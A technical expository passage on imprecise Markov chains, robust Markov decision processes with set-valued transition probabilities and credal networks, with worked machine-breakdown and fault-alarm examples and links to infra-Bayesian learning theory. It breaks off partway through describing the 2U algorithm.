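# Imprecise Markov chains, credal networks and decision processes with set-valued transition probabilities, and what infra-Bayesianism takes from them

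## Sets of probabilities and worst-case expectations

A probabilistic model of a step-by-step process needs probabilities, such as the chance that a machine will break down tomorrow or that a patient will relapse. Imprecise Markov chains, credal networks and decision processes with set-valued transition probabilities replace each single probability distribution with a set of them. These models give the smallest and largest expected values that the sets allow, instead of the one value an ordinary model gives. Satia and Lave brought sets of distributions into planning under uncertainty in 1973. The idea reached Bayesian networks around 1990 and Markov chain theory later that decade. Since 2020 it has also been the starting point of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor developed for research on AI alignment, the problem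 of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

### Three models with exact probabilities

Suppose that a machine is either working or broken on any given day. A Markov chain for the machine rests on the assumption that tomorrow's state depends on today's state and on nothing earlier. Write q(y | x) for the probability of moving from state x to state y, and let h be a payoff that depends on the state. The expected payoff tomorrow, for someone in state x today, is

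$$(Th)(x)=\sum_{y} q(y\mid x)\,h(y).$$

De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) call T the transition operator in *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time*. It turns a payoff that depends on tomorrow's state into an expected payoff that depends on today's, and applying it twice does the same for a payoff that depends on the state the day after tomorrow. For example, a working machine might keep working the next day with probability 0.9, and a broken one might recover with probability 0.6. If h is 1 for working and 0 for broken, then Th is 0.9 in the working state and 0.6 in the broken one. Applying T again gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87 in the working state, which is the probability that a machine working today also works the day after tomorrow.

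A Markov decision process adds someone who acts. In each state s the planner picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability q(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so that the total over an endless future stays finite. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value V(s) of a state is the largest expected discounted total that any policy earns from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

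$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

In words, the best total from s is the largest available sum of a reward now and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. To solve the equation, the planner puts any guess for V into the right-hand side, takes the result as a new guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the only solution.

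A Bayesian network describes several variables at once, with or without an order in time. Its graph has arrows between variables and no loops, and each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. The joint distribution is the product

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{parents}_i).$$

If a worn bearing causes both vibration and heat, and each of these three variables is either present or absent, the network needs five numbers (one for the bearing, two each for vibration and heat), while an arbitrary joint distribution needs seven. All three models consist of conditional distributions, and each of those distributions can be replaced by a set of distributions.

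### Credal sets and their extreme points

A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes. Closed means that the set contains the limits of its convergent sequences, and convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. With three outcomes, the distributions that give no outcome a probability above 1/2 form a credal set. The distributions that give at least one outcome a probability of 1/2 or more do not, because they include the three distributions that make one outcome certain but not the equal mixture of those three, which gives each outcome only 1/3. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the name to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who used it for a closed convex set that represents a belief, and credit Peter Walley with the general theory of imprecise probability built on such sets.

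In practice a credal set usually comes from a few judgements. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Immediate Predictions*, show how each judgement that some expected value lies above or below a given number rules out some distributions. The credal set contains the distributions that remain after all the judgements are applied. If there are finitely many judgements, the set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and its corners are its extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of other members.

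For a credal set M and a payoff f, the lower expectation is the smallest expected value of f over the set, and the upper expectation is the largest:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in M}\sum_{x}p(x)f(x),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in M}\sum_{x}p(x)f(x).$$

A factory's output tomorrow will be full, reduced or nil, with payoffs of 10, 4 and 0. An engineer is willing to say only that the probability of full output is between 0.2 and 0.5, of reduced output between 0.3 and 0.6, and of no output between 0.1 and 0.4. These bounds define a set of probability distributions. At an extreme point of this set, at least two of the three probabilities equal one of their bounds, and the third is whatever makes the sum 1. There are twelve ways to fix two probabilities at bounds. In six of them the third probability falls outside its interval (0.2 for full and 0.3 for reduced would leave 0.5 for nil, which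 is too much). The other six are the extreme points.

| Full | Reduced | Nil | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

So the lower expectation is 3.6 and the upper expectation is 6.6. Checking the corners of the polygon is enough, because every member is a mixture of the corners and its expected payoff is the same mixture of theirs, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. With interval bounds, we can find the lower expectation without listing the corners. We first give every outcome its lower bound, which uses 0.6 of the probability, then assign the remaining 0.4 to the worst outcomes first. Nil output gets 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound, and reduced output gets 0.1. The result is the last row of the table.

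Ordinary expectations add, but the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations, and often more. The lower probabilities of the three outputs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.6, yet a payoff of 1 whatever the output has a lower expectation of exactly 1. The two differ because no single distribution in the set attains all three minima. This failure to add causes much of the difficulty in models with many steps. Working with the bounds instead of the set loses no information, however. The upper expectation of f is minus the lower expectation of −f, so either determines the other, and de Cooman and colleagues, citing Walley, note that specifying a credal set is equivalent to specifying its lower and upper expectations for all payoffs.

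### Choosing by the worst case

Bounds alone do not settle what to do, since one option may have the better lower expectation and another the better upper one. The maximin rule settles it by looking only at the lower figure. If the policy π leads to a credal set M(π) of distributions over everything that may happen, and R is the total reward, the rule picks a policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in M(\pi)} E_P[R].$$

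The worst-case rule can be thought of as a game against nature, an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the least favourable distribution from the set. Kosoy described the rule this way in a 2022 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (episode 14), and said that the sets in infra-Bayesianism are the credal sets of imprecise probability theory.

One argument for the rule is that the expected reward is no lower than the figure the planner relied on, whichever member of the set is correct. Kosoy and Pathak also point out that the rule follows from natural axioms on preferences. Its drawback is caution. A maximin planner would take a sure payment of 4 over the factory's uncertain payoff, because the factory's worst-case expected payoff is 3.6, even though its expected payoff exceeds 4 at five of the six extreme points in the table. Someone who put equal weight on the six points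 would expect about 5.07 from the factory and would choose it. Whether that choice is reasonable depends on whether there is any basis for the equal weights, and a person who writes down a credal set usually means that there is none.

### Ignorance and variation

A credal set can describe two different situations. In one, there is a single true distribution, which is unknown. In the other, the distribution may change from draw to draw but always stays within the set. The two situations are equivalent for a single draw but not for two draws.

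If a coin's probability of heads lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the possible range for the probability of exactly one head in two tosses depends on whether and how the coin's probability can change between tosses. If the coin has one fixed but unknown probability of heads p, the answer is 2p(1 − p), which ranges from 3/8 to 1/2. If each toss can have its own probability of heads, but not one that depends on earlier results, the range widens to between 3/8 and 5/8, with the upper end reached when the probability is 1/4 for one toss and 3/4 for the other. If the second toss's probability can also depend on the first result, the range is 1/4 to 3/4, because tails can be likely after a head and heads likely after a tail, or the reverse.

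The method of extreme points fails for the fixed coin. The chance of exactly one head in two tosses is 2p(1 − p), which is not linear in p, and its largest value, 1/2, occurs at p = 1/2, in the middle of the interval. Convexity, which is harmless for one draw, can also change the answer here. If the coin's probability of heads were either 1/4 or 3/4 and nothing between, the chance of exactly one head would be 3/8 in both cases, but filling in the interval would raise the largest chance to 1/2. One can avoid this by forming mixtures of distributions over both tosses together, not over each toss.

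Authors do not always separate ignorance from variation. De Cooman and colleagues motivate their Markov chains by transition probabilities that are "not well known", which sounds like ignorance of something fixed, but their calculations let the probabilities change in every situation and depend on the whole past. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) is explicitly motivated by variation, and uses credal sets for data whose distribution shifts between training and use. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) combines the two. A learner chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, each of which has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set on every round. The learner can hope to learn the set, but the adversary's choices within it may follow no pattern. Decision processes, credal networks and imprecise Markov chains also differ in which of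 these situations they describe, and the choice affects both the bounds and how hard they are to compute.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A learner begins without knowing which process it faces. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and the learner's next action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. For example, a lever might always release seeds unless it was the last lever a bird stepped on, in which case it releases them half the time. In the classical theory, a hypothesis is one fully specified environment. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, usually with a prior probability for each, and the case is realisable if the true environment belongs to the class.

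When it does not, the case is unrealisable, and learning can go wrong forever. For example, an observer of coin tosses might assume that the tosses are independent with one unknown probability of heads, and that all values of this probability are equally likely beforehand. After n tosses with k heads, Bayes's rule puts the probability of another head at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven tosses the observer gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After fifteen tosses the probability is 6/17, about 0.35, just before sixteen heads. More data never help, because the pattern was not among the hypotheses.

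Infra-Bayesian authors hold that a capable agent in the real world will normally have no hypothesis that is exactly true. Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the agent's environment is the entire world, which contains the agent and may contain others more complex than it, so a perfect description would take too much computation for the agent to use. A program can hold a compressed description of itself, so the popular argument that an agent cannot fit a model of itself inside its own head is too strong. A safer argument is that an agent with fewer possible states than its surroundings cannot have a separate state for each way they might be. Kosoy and Pathak add a difficulty that does not depend on size. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that learns to do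 well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player has the wrong hypotheses.

The proposed remedy is to let a hypothesis describe the environment only in part. Diffractor and Vanessa's example is the property that every other bit of a sequence is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions over sequences that assign probability 1 to a 0 at each of those positions. It leaves the other bits unconstrained, whereas a single distribution would have to assign them probabilities. Suppose that a learner may bet one unit at even odds on each bit, or abstain. At the constrained positions, betting on 0 has a lower expectation of 1. At the other positions, betting on either value has a lower expectation of −1, while abstaining has 0. The maximin rule therefore recommends betting on 0 at the constrained positions and abstaining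 elsewhere.

This weakens the assumption of realisability but does not remove it, since some hypothesis in the class must still be true of the environment. Including the set of all distributions always ensures this, but the lower expectation over that set is just the worst payoff, which gives no guidance. A useful hypothesis must be a set large enough to contain the true distribution but small enough to guarantee an expected payoff above the worst one.

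The simplest infra-Bayesian hypotheses, called crisp causal laws, are sets of environments, described by the distributions over histories that they produce under each policy. The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* connects these laws with decision processes whose transitions are credal sets. Decision processes with sets of transition probabilities go back to Satia and Lave. Which parts of the infra-Bayesian notion of a hypothesis were already present in the older models?

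## 1973 to 1994: the first decision processes with unknown transition probabilities

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, studied decision processes with finitely many states, discounted rewards and transition probabilities that are constant over time but unknown to the planner. Others had already dropped the assumption of known probabilities. *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021) begins its list of early works with one by Silver from 1963, and Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* appeared in 1967. Satia and Lave treated the uncertainty in two ways. One is Bayesian and puts a prior distribution on the unknown probabilities. The other is game-theoretic and needs only a set of candidate distributions for each state and action. It has a max-min version, where nature works against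 the planner, and a max-max version, where nature helps.

Later accounts differ slightly on the sets Satia and Lave used. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes an upper and a lower bound on each transition probability. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) describes a transition matrix confined to a polytope, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Bounds on single probabilities are also linear inequalities, so in both accounts each state-action pair has a credal set with finitely many extreme points.

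### The max-min Bellman equation

Write M(s, a) for the credal set over next states when the planner takes action a in state s. The max-min value of a state satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in M(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a lower expectation in place of the expectation. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the max-max equation.

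Call the right-hand side, as a function of V, the operator B. In the exact case B brings any two guesses closer together by a factor of γ, and the inner minimum does not spoil this. Suppose that two guesses U and V differ by at most d in every state. Fix a state and an action, and let p be a distribution in M(s, a) that attains the minimum for V. The minimum for U cannot exceed the expected value of U under that same p, which is at most d above the expected value of V under p. So the minimum for U is at most the minimum for V plus d. Swapping U and V gives the same bound the other way. The discount shrinks the difference to γd, and taking the best action on both sides cannot widen it, by the same reasoning with a maximum in place of the minimum. Hence

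$$\max_s|(BU)(s)-(BV)(s)|\le\gamma\,\max_s|U(s)-V(s)|.$$

An operator with this property is a contraction, so the max-min equation, like the exact one, has a single solution, and applying B repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. The argument does not require M(s, a) to be convex. Iyengar reports that Satia's 1968 work assumed convexity but that its proof did not need it.

The contraction argument does not show that the solution equals the planner's objective, the largest worst-case total over an endless future. Iyengar notes that Satia did not prove this explicitly. The missing step is to split the minimum over whole futures into a minimum over the next transition and a minimum over everything after it. This split is valid only if nature's choice now does not restrict its choices later, an assumption called rectangularity.

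Satia and Lave's transition probabilities are fixed and unknown, whereas the equation lets nature choose them again at every step. That difference changed the bounds for the two tosses of a coin, but here it often does not. Iyengar proves that a policy that always takes the same action in the same state has the same worst-case total either way. Once such a policy is in place, nature faces a decision process of its own, and one of its best replies is to choose the same distribution every time a state recurs. The equivalence no longer holds if the planner may learn from past transitions, because the planner can learn fixed probabilities but perhaps not changing ones.

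### A machine that may break down

A machine is either good or broken, and once broken it earns 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9. Each day the machine is good, the owner can run it hard or service it while it runs slowly. Running it hard earns 1 and keeps it good the next day with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. Servicing it earns 0.6 and keeps it good with probability 0.95. If an action earns r and keeps the machine good with probability p, repeating it every day is worth V = r + 0.9pV, so V = r/(1 − 0.9p).

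| Chance that running keeps the machine good | Run every day | Service every day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.57 | 4.14 |
| 0.85 | 4.26 | 4.14 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 4.14 |

The max-min value of a good machine is 4.14, and the max-min owner services it. The max-max value is 5.26, and the max-max owner runs it. An owner who replaces the interval with its midpoint also runs it and expects 4.26. Running and servicing are equally good at a probability of about 0.843, just below the midpoint, so a slightly lower estimate would reverse this owner's decision. Servicing is better than running by 0.57 if the true probability is 0.8 and worse by 1.13 if it is 0.9.

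Starting the iteration from V = 0 gives the max-min values for one remaining day, two remaining days and so on. For the good machine, the first six values are 1, 1.72, 2.24, 2.61, 2.88 and 3.07, and running is the better first action in each case. With seven days left, servicing earns 3.23 and running earns 3.21. Servicing stays ahead for longer horizons because enough days remain to benefit from keeping the machine good.

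### The Bayesian planner and the two game values

A Bayesian owner needs a prior. If the probability is fixed and the owner considers all values between 0.8 and 0.9 equally likely, running every day is worth the average of 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 4.31. This exceeds the 4.26 at the midpoint because the function curves upwards, so values above the midpoint raise the average more than values below it lower it. If the probability were drawn afresh from the same prior each day, only its mean would matter, and the value would be 4.26.

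The Bayesian problem is generally much harder than either game, because every observed transition changes the planner's beliefs, and the best action depends on those beliefs as well as the state. With a Dirichlet prior, a common choice according to *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty*, the beliefs reduce to counts of the transitions seen so far. These counts grow without limit, so a problem with two states becomes one with infinitely many.

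Satia and Lave approached the Bayesian problem with implicit enumeration, which searches a tree of plans and discards a branch, without examining every plan in it, once an upper bound on their values falls below a value that another branch guarantees. The max-min and max-max games supply the bounds. The max-min policy earns at least the max-min value under every distribution in the sets, so it also earns at least that much on average under any prior on them, and the Bayesian optimum is at least as high. No policy earns more than the max-max value under any distribution in the sets, so no average can exceed it either.

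The Bayesian value of the machine therefore lies between 4.14 and 5.26 before any search. A plan that starts by running the machine earns 1 and leaves a good machine with probability 0.85. A good machine is again worth between 4.14 and 5.26, discounted by 0.9, so after one step of search the plan's value lies between 4.17 and 5.03. The value of a plan that starts with servicing lies between 4.14 and 5.10. These ranges overlap, so neither plan can be ruled out yet. Each further day of search multiplies the width of a range by the discounted probability that the machine stays good, which is about 0.77 after running and 0.86 after servicing. The bounds take little computation and are always valid, but with a discount factor near 1 the search may have to look many days ahead before it can rule out any plan. Satia and Lave also discuss asymptotically Bayes-optimal policies, which match the Bayesian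 optimum only in the limit.

### Does the 1973 policy iteration converge?

Satia and Lave gave variants of policy iteration for the two games. With exact probabilities, policy iteration evaluates the current policy by solving linear equations for what that policy earns from each state, then improves it by choosing in each state the action that is best if those values apply from the next step on. The values never fall from one round to the next and there are finitely many policies, so the process stops at an optimal policy.

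In the max-min game, evaluation is itself a minimisation, because what a policy earns depends on nature. Iyengar describes Satia and Lave's way of doing it:

1. Choose any allowed distribution for each state and solve the linear equations for V.
2. Hold V fixed and find, for each state, the allowed distribution that gives the lowest expected value.
3. If these distributions reproduce V, stop. Otherwise solve the equations again with them.

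Suppose the owner of the machine starts with the policy of running and the distribution that keeps the machine good with probability 0.9. The equations give a good machine a value of 5.26. A good machine is worth more than a broken one, so the worst distribution keeps it good with probability 0.8, and the equations now give 3.57. The worst distribution doesn't change again, so the evaluation stops. To improve the policy, the owner compares running, at 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3.57 = 3.57, with servicing, at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 3.57 = 3.65, and switches to servicing. Evaluating that policy gives 4.14. Running for one day and servicing afterwards would give only 3.98, so the method stops at the max-min policy after one change.

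Iyengar writes that it is unclear whether this evaluation loop converges, and that Satia and Lave do not show that it does. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) lists the 1973 method among early attempts whose convergence guarantees "are in doubt", citing Kaufman and Schaefer.

There is now a proof that the loop Iyengar describes converges. Zhong and Ye (2026) analyse an evaluation procedure with the same steps in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Let u be the policy's value under nature's current distributions. The new distributions minimise the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of u, so one step under them gives at most u in every state. Further steps cannot raise the result, so the next value u′ is at most u. It is also at most the result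 of applying the policy's worst-case operator once to u, and at least the policy's true worst-case value. That operator is a contraction, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the sets are polytopes and nature always picks corners, there are finitely many combinations, and the loop ends after finitely many rounds.

Zhong and Ye also bound the number of policy changes. With A state-action pairs, S states and a discount factor of 0.9, their bound is 29(A − S). For the machine, which has three pairs and two states and needed one change, the bound is 29.

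So the gap in 1973 was in the proof, at least if each evaluation runs until its stopping test. But Ho and colleagues class the method as a *modified* policy iteration, which cuts evaluation short. The planner's improvements then push the values up, nature's replies push them down, and the algorithm can return to where it began. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, recount how this misled people working on Markov games, in which two players with opposed interests jointly determine the transitions. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's 1969 algorithm holds the opponent's policy fixed during evaluation, and Van der Wal showed in 1978 that it can loop for ever. Filar and Tolwinski published a repair with a convergence proof in 1991, but Badger and colleagues give small games on which the repaired algorithm also fails. Hoffman and Karp's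 slower method, which computes the opponent's full best reply at each evaluation, does converge.

### Linear inequalities on the transitions

Chelsea White and Hany Eldeib (spelled El-Deib in the earlier paper) studied imprecise rewards before imprecise transitions. In White and El-Deib (1986), *Parameter Imprecision in Finite State, Finite Action Dynamic Programs*, the reward or preference structure depends linearly, up to a constant, on an unknown parameter. The planner knows only a set that contains the parameter and learns nothing more about it once the process starts. They look for all the strategies that are optimal for some value of the parameter, and they give conditions under which some strategy maximises the worst-case expected reward.

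In the machine example, an unknown reward is easier to handle than an unknown transition probability because the value of a strategy is linear in the reward. If running keeps the machine good with probability exactly 0.85 and servicing earns an unknown amount w between 0.5 and 0.7, servicing every day is worth w/0.145 and running every day is worth 4.26. Running is optimal when w is below about 0.617 and servicing is optimal above that, so the answer includes both strategies. An unknown transition probability p enters the value through 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is not linear because the same probability applies again on every later day.

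White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, turned to the transitions. For each state and action, finitely many linear inequalities constrain the vector of transition probabilities. They suggest that the inequalities can express statistical confidence limits or ordinary statements about what is likely. Iyengar complains that they and Satia and Lave do not discuss how to construct the set, and it is true that naming two sources of inequalities falls short of a recipe for choosing them. The form is flexible, though. If the matrix B and the vector c collect the inequalities for one state and action, the inner minimum in the Bellman equation is a linear programme:

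$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad Bp\le c,\quad \sum_{s'}p(s')=1,\quad p\ge 0.$$

Suppose a machine can be good, worn or broken tomorrow, with values 4, 3 and 0. An engineer says that good is at least as likely as worn, worn is at least as likely as broken, and broken has a probability of at most 0.1. Only the last statement bounds a single probability. The set of distributions that satisfy all three statements has four extreme points, (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), in the order good, worn, broken. Their expected values are 4, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.15, so the lower expectation is 3.15.

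Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value and one variable for each constraint. Here the dual variable for the cap on breakdowns is 3.5, so raising the cap from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the worst case by 0.35, to 2.8. The dual variable for "worn is at least as likely as broken" is 0, so dropping that statement would not change the worst case. An engineer who can refine only one judgement should therefore refine the chance of a breakdown.

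With exact probabilities, a single linear programme can solve the whole planning problem by finding the smallest V that is at least r(s, a) + γΣp(s′)V(s′) for every state and action. With a credal set, V(s) need only be at least the minimum of this expression over p, so the constraint holds if any p in the set satisfies it. Both p and V are then unknowns, and because the constraint multiplies them together, the problem is no longer convex. Iyengar concluded that the linear programming method has no tractable analogue for credal sets. Zhong and Ye nevertheless construct a single exact programme for sets of White and Eldeib's kind. Its variables and constraints encode an entire run of policy iteration, and for a fixed discount factor its size grows polynomially with the input.

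White and Eldeib's own algorithms are iterative. Successive approximation applies B repeatedly, solving one linear programme for each state and action in every round. The method is simple, but it is slow when the discount factor is close to 1. On the two-state machine, it takes 36 rounds from V = 0 to come within 0.01 of the answer, whereas policy iteration needed two evaluations.

Bounds on the remaining error help to decide when to stop. Adding a constant to every value adds γ times that constant to the result of B, whether or not the probabilities are exact. So if the last round raised every value by at least m and at most m′, all the later rounds together will raise each value by at least γm/(1 − γ) and at most γm′/(1 − γ). On the machine's seventh round, the broken state rose by 0 and the good state by 0.154, so its final value is between 3.23 and 4.62. White and Eldeib report bounds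 at least as tight as those then available for exact probabilities.

Reward revision replaces the transition probabilities p with simpler ones, p̂, and corrects for the difference by adding γΣ(p(s′) − p̂(s′))V(s′) to the reward, where V is the current guess at the value function. Solving the simpler process gives the next guess, and the correction is exact once V is right.

Where policy iteration solves a set of equations to evaluate each policy, modified policy iteration uses a few rounds of successive approximation. Puterman and Shin (1978) developed it for exact probabilities in *Modified Policy Iteration Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, and proved that it converges at least as quickly as successive approximation. It is attractive for imprecise models because an evaluation round needs a linear programme only for the action the policy takes in each state. With ten actions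 in each state, that is a tenth as many programmes as a full round needs.

Ho and colleagues' doubt about Satia and Lave's method also applies to White and Eldeib's, which cuts evaluation short by design. *Robust Modified Policy Iteration* (Kaufman and Schaefer, 2013) gives a version that provably converges, even when the inner problem is solved only to within a set tolerance. Ho and colleagues regard it as the first such method with a provable guarantee. In each of its evaluation rounds, nature chooses the worst distribution afresh.

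## 1990 to 2005: Bayesian networks whose probabilities are sets

Credal sets entered decision processes because planners could not trust their estimates of the transition probabilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence had the same problem with Bayesian networks. A network requires a probability for every variable under every combination of its parents' values, and often nobody can supply them all.

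Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, illustrate set-valued probabilities with US intelligence estimate 29-51, which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". When asked for odds, the analysts gave answers from 20/80 to 80/20 in favour of an attack, so the probability could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

Mauá and Cozman draw the reasoning behind the estimate as a graph of eight events. The assassination of Tito, Yugoslavia's leader, or a coup could change the regime, which could lead the Soviet Union to decide to invade. That decision would affect propaganda, the military build-up and the chance of an attack, and whether an invasion happens depends on the attack and the build-up. A Bayesian network on this graph needs 18 probabilities, while an arbitrary joint distribution needs 255. But analysts who could not narrow the chance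 of an attack beyond 0.2 to 0.8 are unlikely to have had exact values for all 18.

Lamata and Moral seem to have published the first Bayesian networks with set-valued probabilities, in 1990. Tessem followed in 1992 with a way to pass probability intervals from variable to variable, and Cano, Delgado and Moral in 1993 with an axiomatic framework for passing whole sets of distributions. Missing probabilities were one motive. Another was that artificial intelligence had several competing accounts of uncertainty, including Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives weight to sets of outcomes instead of single ones, and many of these accounts can be restated in terms of credal sets. Zaffalon proposed the name "credal network", which Cozman used in the title of *Credal networks* (2000).

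### The strong extension

A credal network has the graph of a Bayesian network and a credal set M_i(π) for each variable X_i and each combination π of its parents' values. The network is separately specified if the choice of a distribution from one of these sets places no restriction on the choice from any other. Picking one distribution from every set gives an ordinary Bayesian network. A credal network therefore amounts to a collection of Bayesian networks on the same graph, and its strong extension is the convex hull of their joint distributions:

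$$K=\mathrm{conv}\Big\{\prod_{i}p(x_i\mid \mathrm{parents}_i)\;:\;p(\cdot\mid\pi)\in M_i(\pi)\ \text{for all } i,\pi\Big\}.$$

The convex hull contains mixtures of Bayesian networks, and a mixture need not respect the graph. Suppose that two unconnected machines each fail with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. In an equal mixture of "both at 0.1" and "both at 0.3", each machine fails with probability 0.2 and both fail with probability 0.05, whereas independence would give 0.04. The machines are independent at every extreme point of the strong extension but not at every point inside it. This property is called strong independence, and Mauá and Cozman prove that the strong extension is the largest credal set that has it for all the independences in the graph. (Epistemic irrelevance, a weaker assumption, leads to a larger set.)

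### A fault and an alarm

Let A be a fault in a machine and B an alarm, with an arrow from A to B. Write a for P(A), b for P(B | A) and c for P(B | not A). An engineer puts a between 0.2 and 0.4, b between 0.7 and 0.9, and c between 0.1 and 0.3. Then

$$P(B)=ab+(1-a)c,\qquad P(A\mid B)=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)c}.$$

Each interval has two ends, so there are eight combinations.

| a | b | c | P(B) | P(A given B) |
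|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | **0.22** | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.38 | **0.37** |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | **0.86** |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.54** | 0.67 |

The alarm sounds with a probability between 0.22 and 0.54, and after an alarm the probability of a fault is between 0.37 and 0.86. The four bounds occur at four different extreme points. P(B) rises with a, b and c, but P(A | B) falls as c rises, because frequent false alarms make an alarm weaker evidence of a fault. The network with the lowest probability of an alarm gives a 0.64 probability of a fault after an alarm, far above the true lower bound of 0.37. Dividing the lowest joint probability of a fault and an alarm, 0.14, by the highest probability of an alarm, 0.54, gives 0.26, which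 is too low because 0.14 requires a = 0.2 and 0.54 requires a = 0.4.

The answer also depends on separate specification, which plays the same role in networks as rectangularity does in decision processes. Suppose the engineer believes that the alarm is either insensitive, with b = 0.7 and c = 0.1, or sensitive, with b = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The bounds on P(B) stay the same, but those on P(A | B) narrow to 0.43 and 0.82, because combinations such as b = 0.7 with c = 0.3 are no longer possible. Da Rocha and Cozman (2002), in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, call sets of whole tables like these extensive, and complain that earlier work had neglected the difference between extensive and separately specified sets.

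### Why the extreme points suffice, and how many there are

The table lists only the ends of the intervals, but its bounds hold for everything between them. In any Bayesian network in the collection, we can fix every local distribution except one. A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums of products, and each product contains the free distribution at most once, so the numerator and denominator are both linear in it. Along a line segment, a ratio of linear functions with a positive denominator only rises, only falls or stays constant, so its largest value over the credal set occurs at an extreme point. Moving each local distribution in turn to such a point never lowers the conditional probability, and it leaves a network whose local distributions are all extreme points.

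A credal network with two unconnected coin tosses has a separate set of probabilities for each toss, so it describes a coin whose probability of heads may differ between tosses, not one with a fixed but unknown probability.

When each credal set has finitely many extreme points, the problem becomes a choice among finitely many Bayesian networks. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998), in *2U*, made this reduction and pointed out that it allows exact combinatorial methods. But the number of networks is the product of the numbers of extreme points in the credal sets. If all 18 probabilities in the intelligence network were intervals, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 networks to solve. Da Rocha and Cozman consider four variables with three states each, one of them a child of the other three. The child needs 27 credal sets and its parents need one each, so with three extreme points in every set there are 3³⁰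 combinations, about 200 trillion. Mauá and Cozman prove that every combination is an extreme point of the strong extension, so none can be discarded beforehand as redundant.

### The 2U algorithm

A polytree is a directed graph that has no cycles even when one ignores the direction of its arrows. Removing any arrow splits the graph in two, so Judea Pearl's algorithm for exact probabilities computes two messages per arrow, one in each direction. Each message summarises the part of the graph it comes from. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's 2U algorithm does the same for polytrees of binary variables, but its messages are intervals.

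The example now has a third variable, C, which represents whether an operator reports a problem. The operator reports one with probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if the alarm has sounded, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it has not. After receiving a report, the engineer wants bounds on P(A | C).

1. **From C to B.** The report affects beliefs about the alarm only through the ratio ℓ = P(C | B) / P(C | not B). Its smallest value is 0.8/0.4 = 2 and its largest is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.
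2. **From B to A.** The corresponding ratio for the fault is P(C | A) / P(C | not A) = (ℓb + 1 − b) / (ℓc + 1 − c). Trying both ends of the intervals for ℓ, b and c gives eight values, of which the smallest is 1.7/1.3 = 1.31 and the largest is 4.15/1.35 = 3.07.
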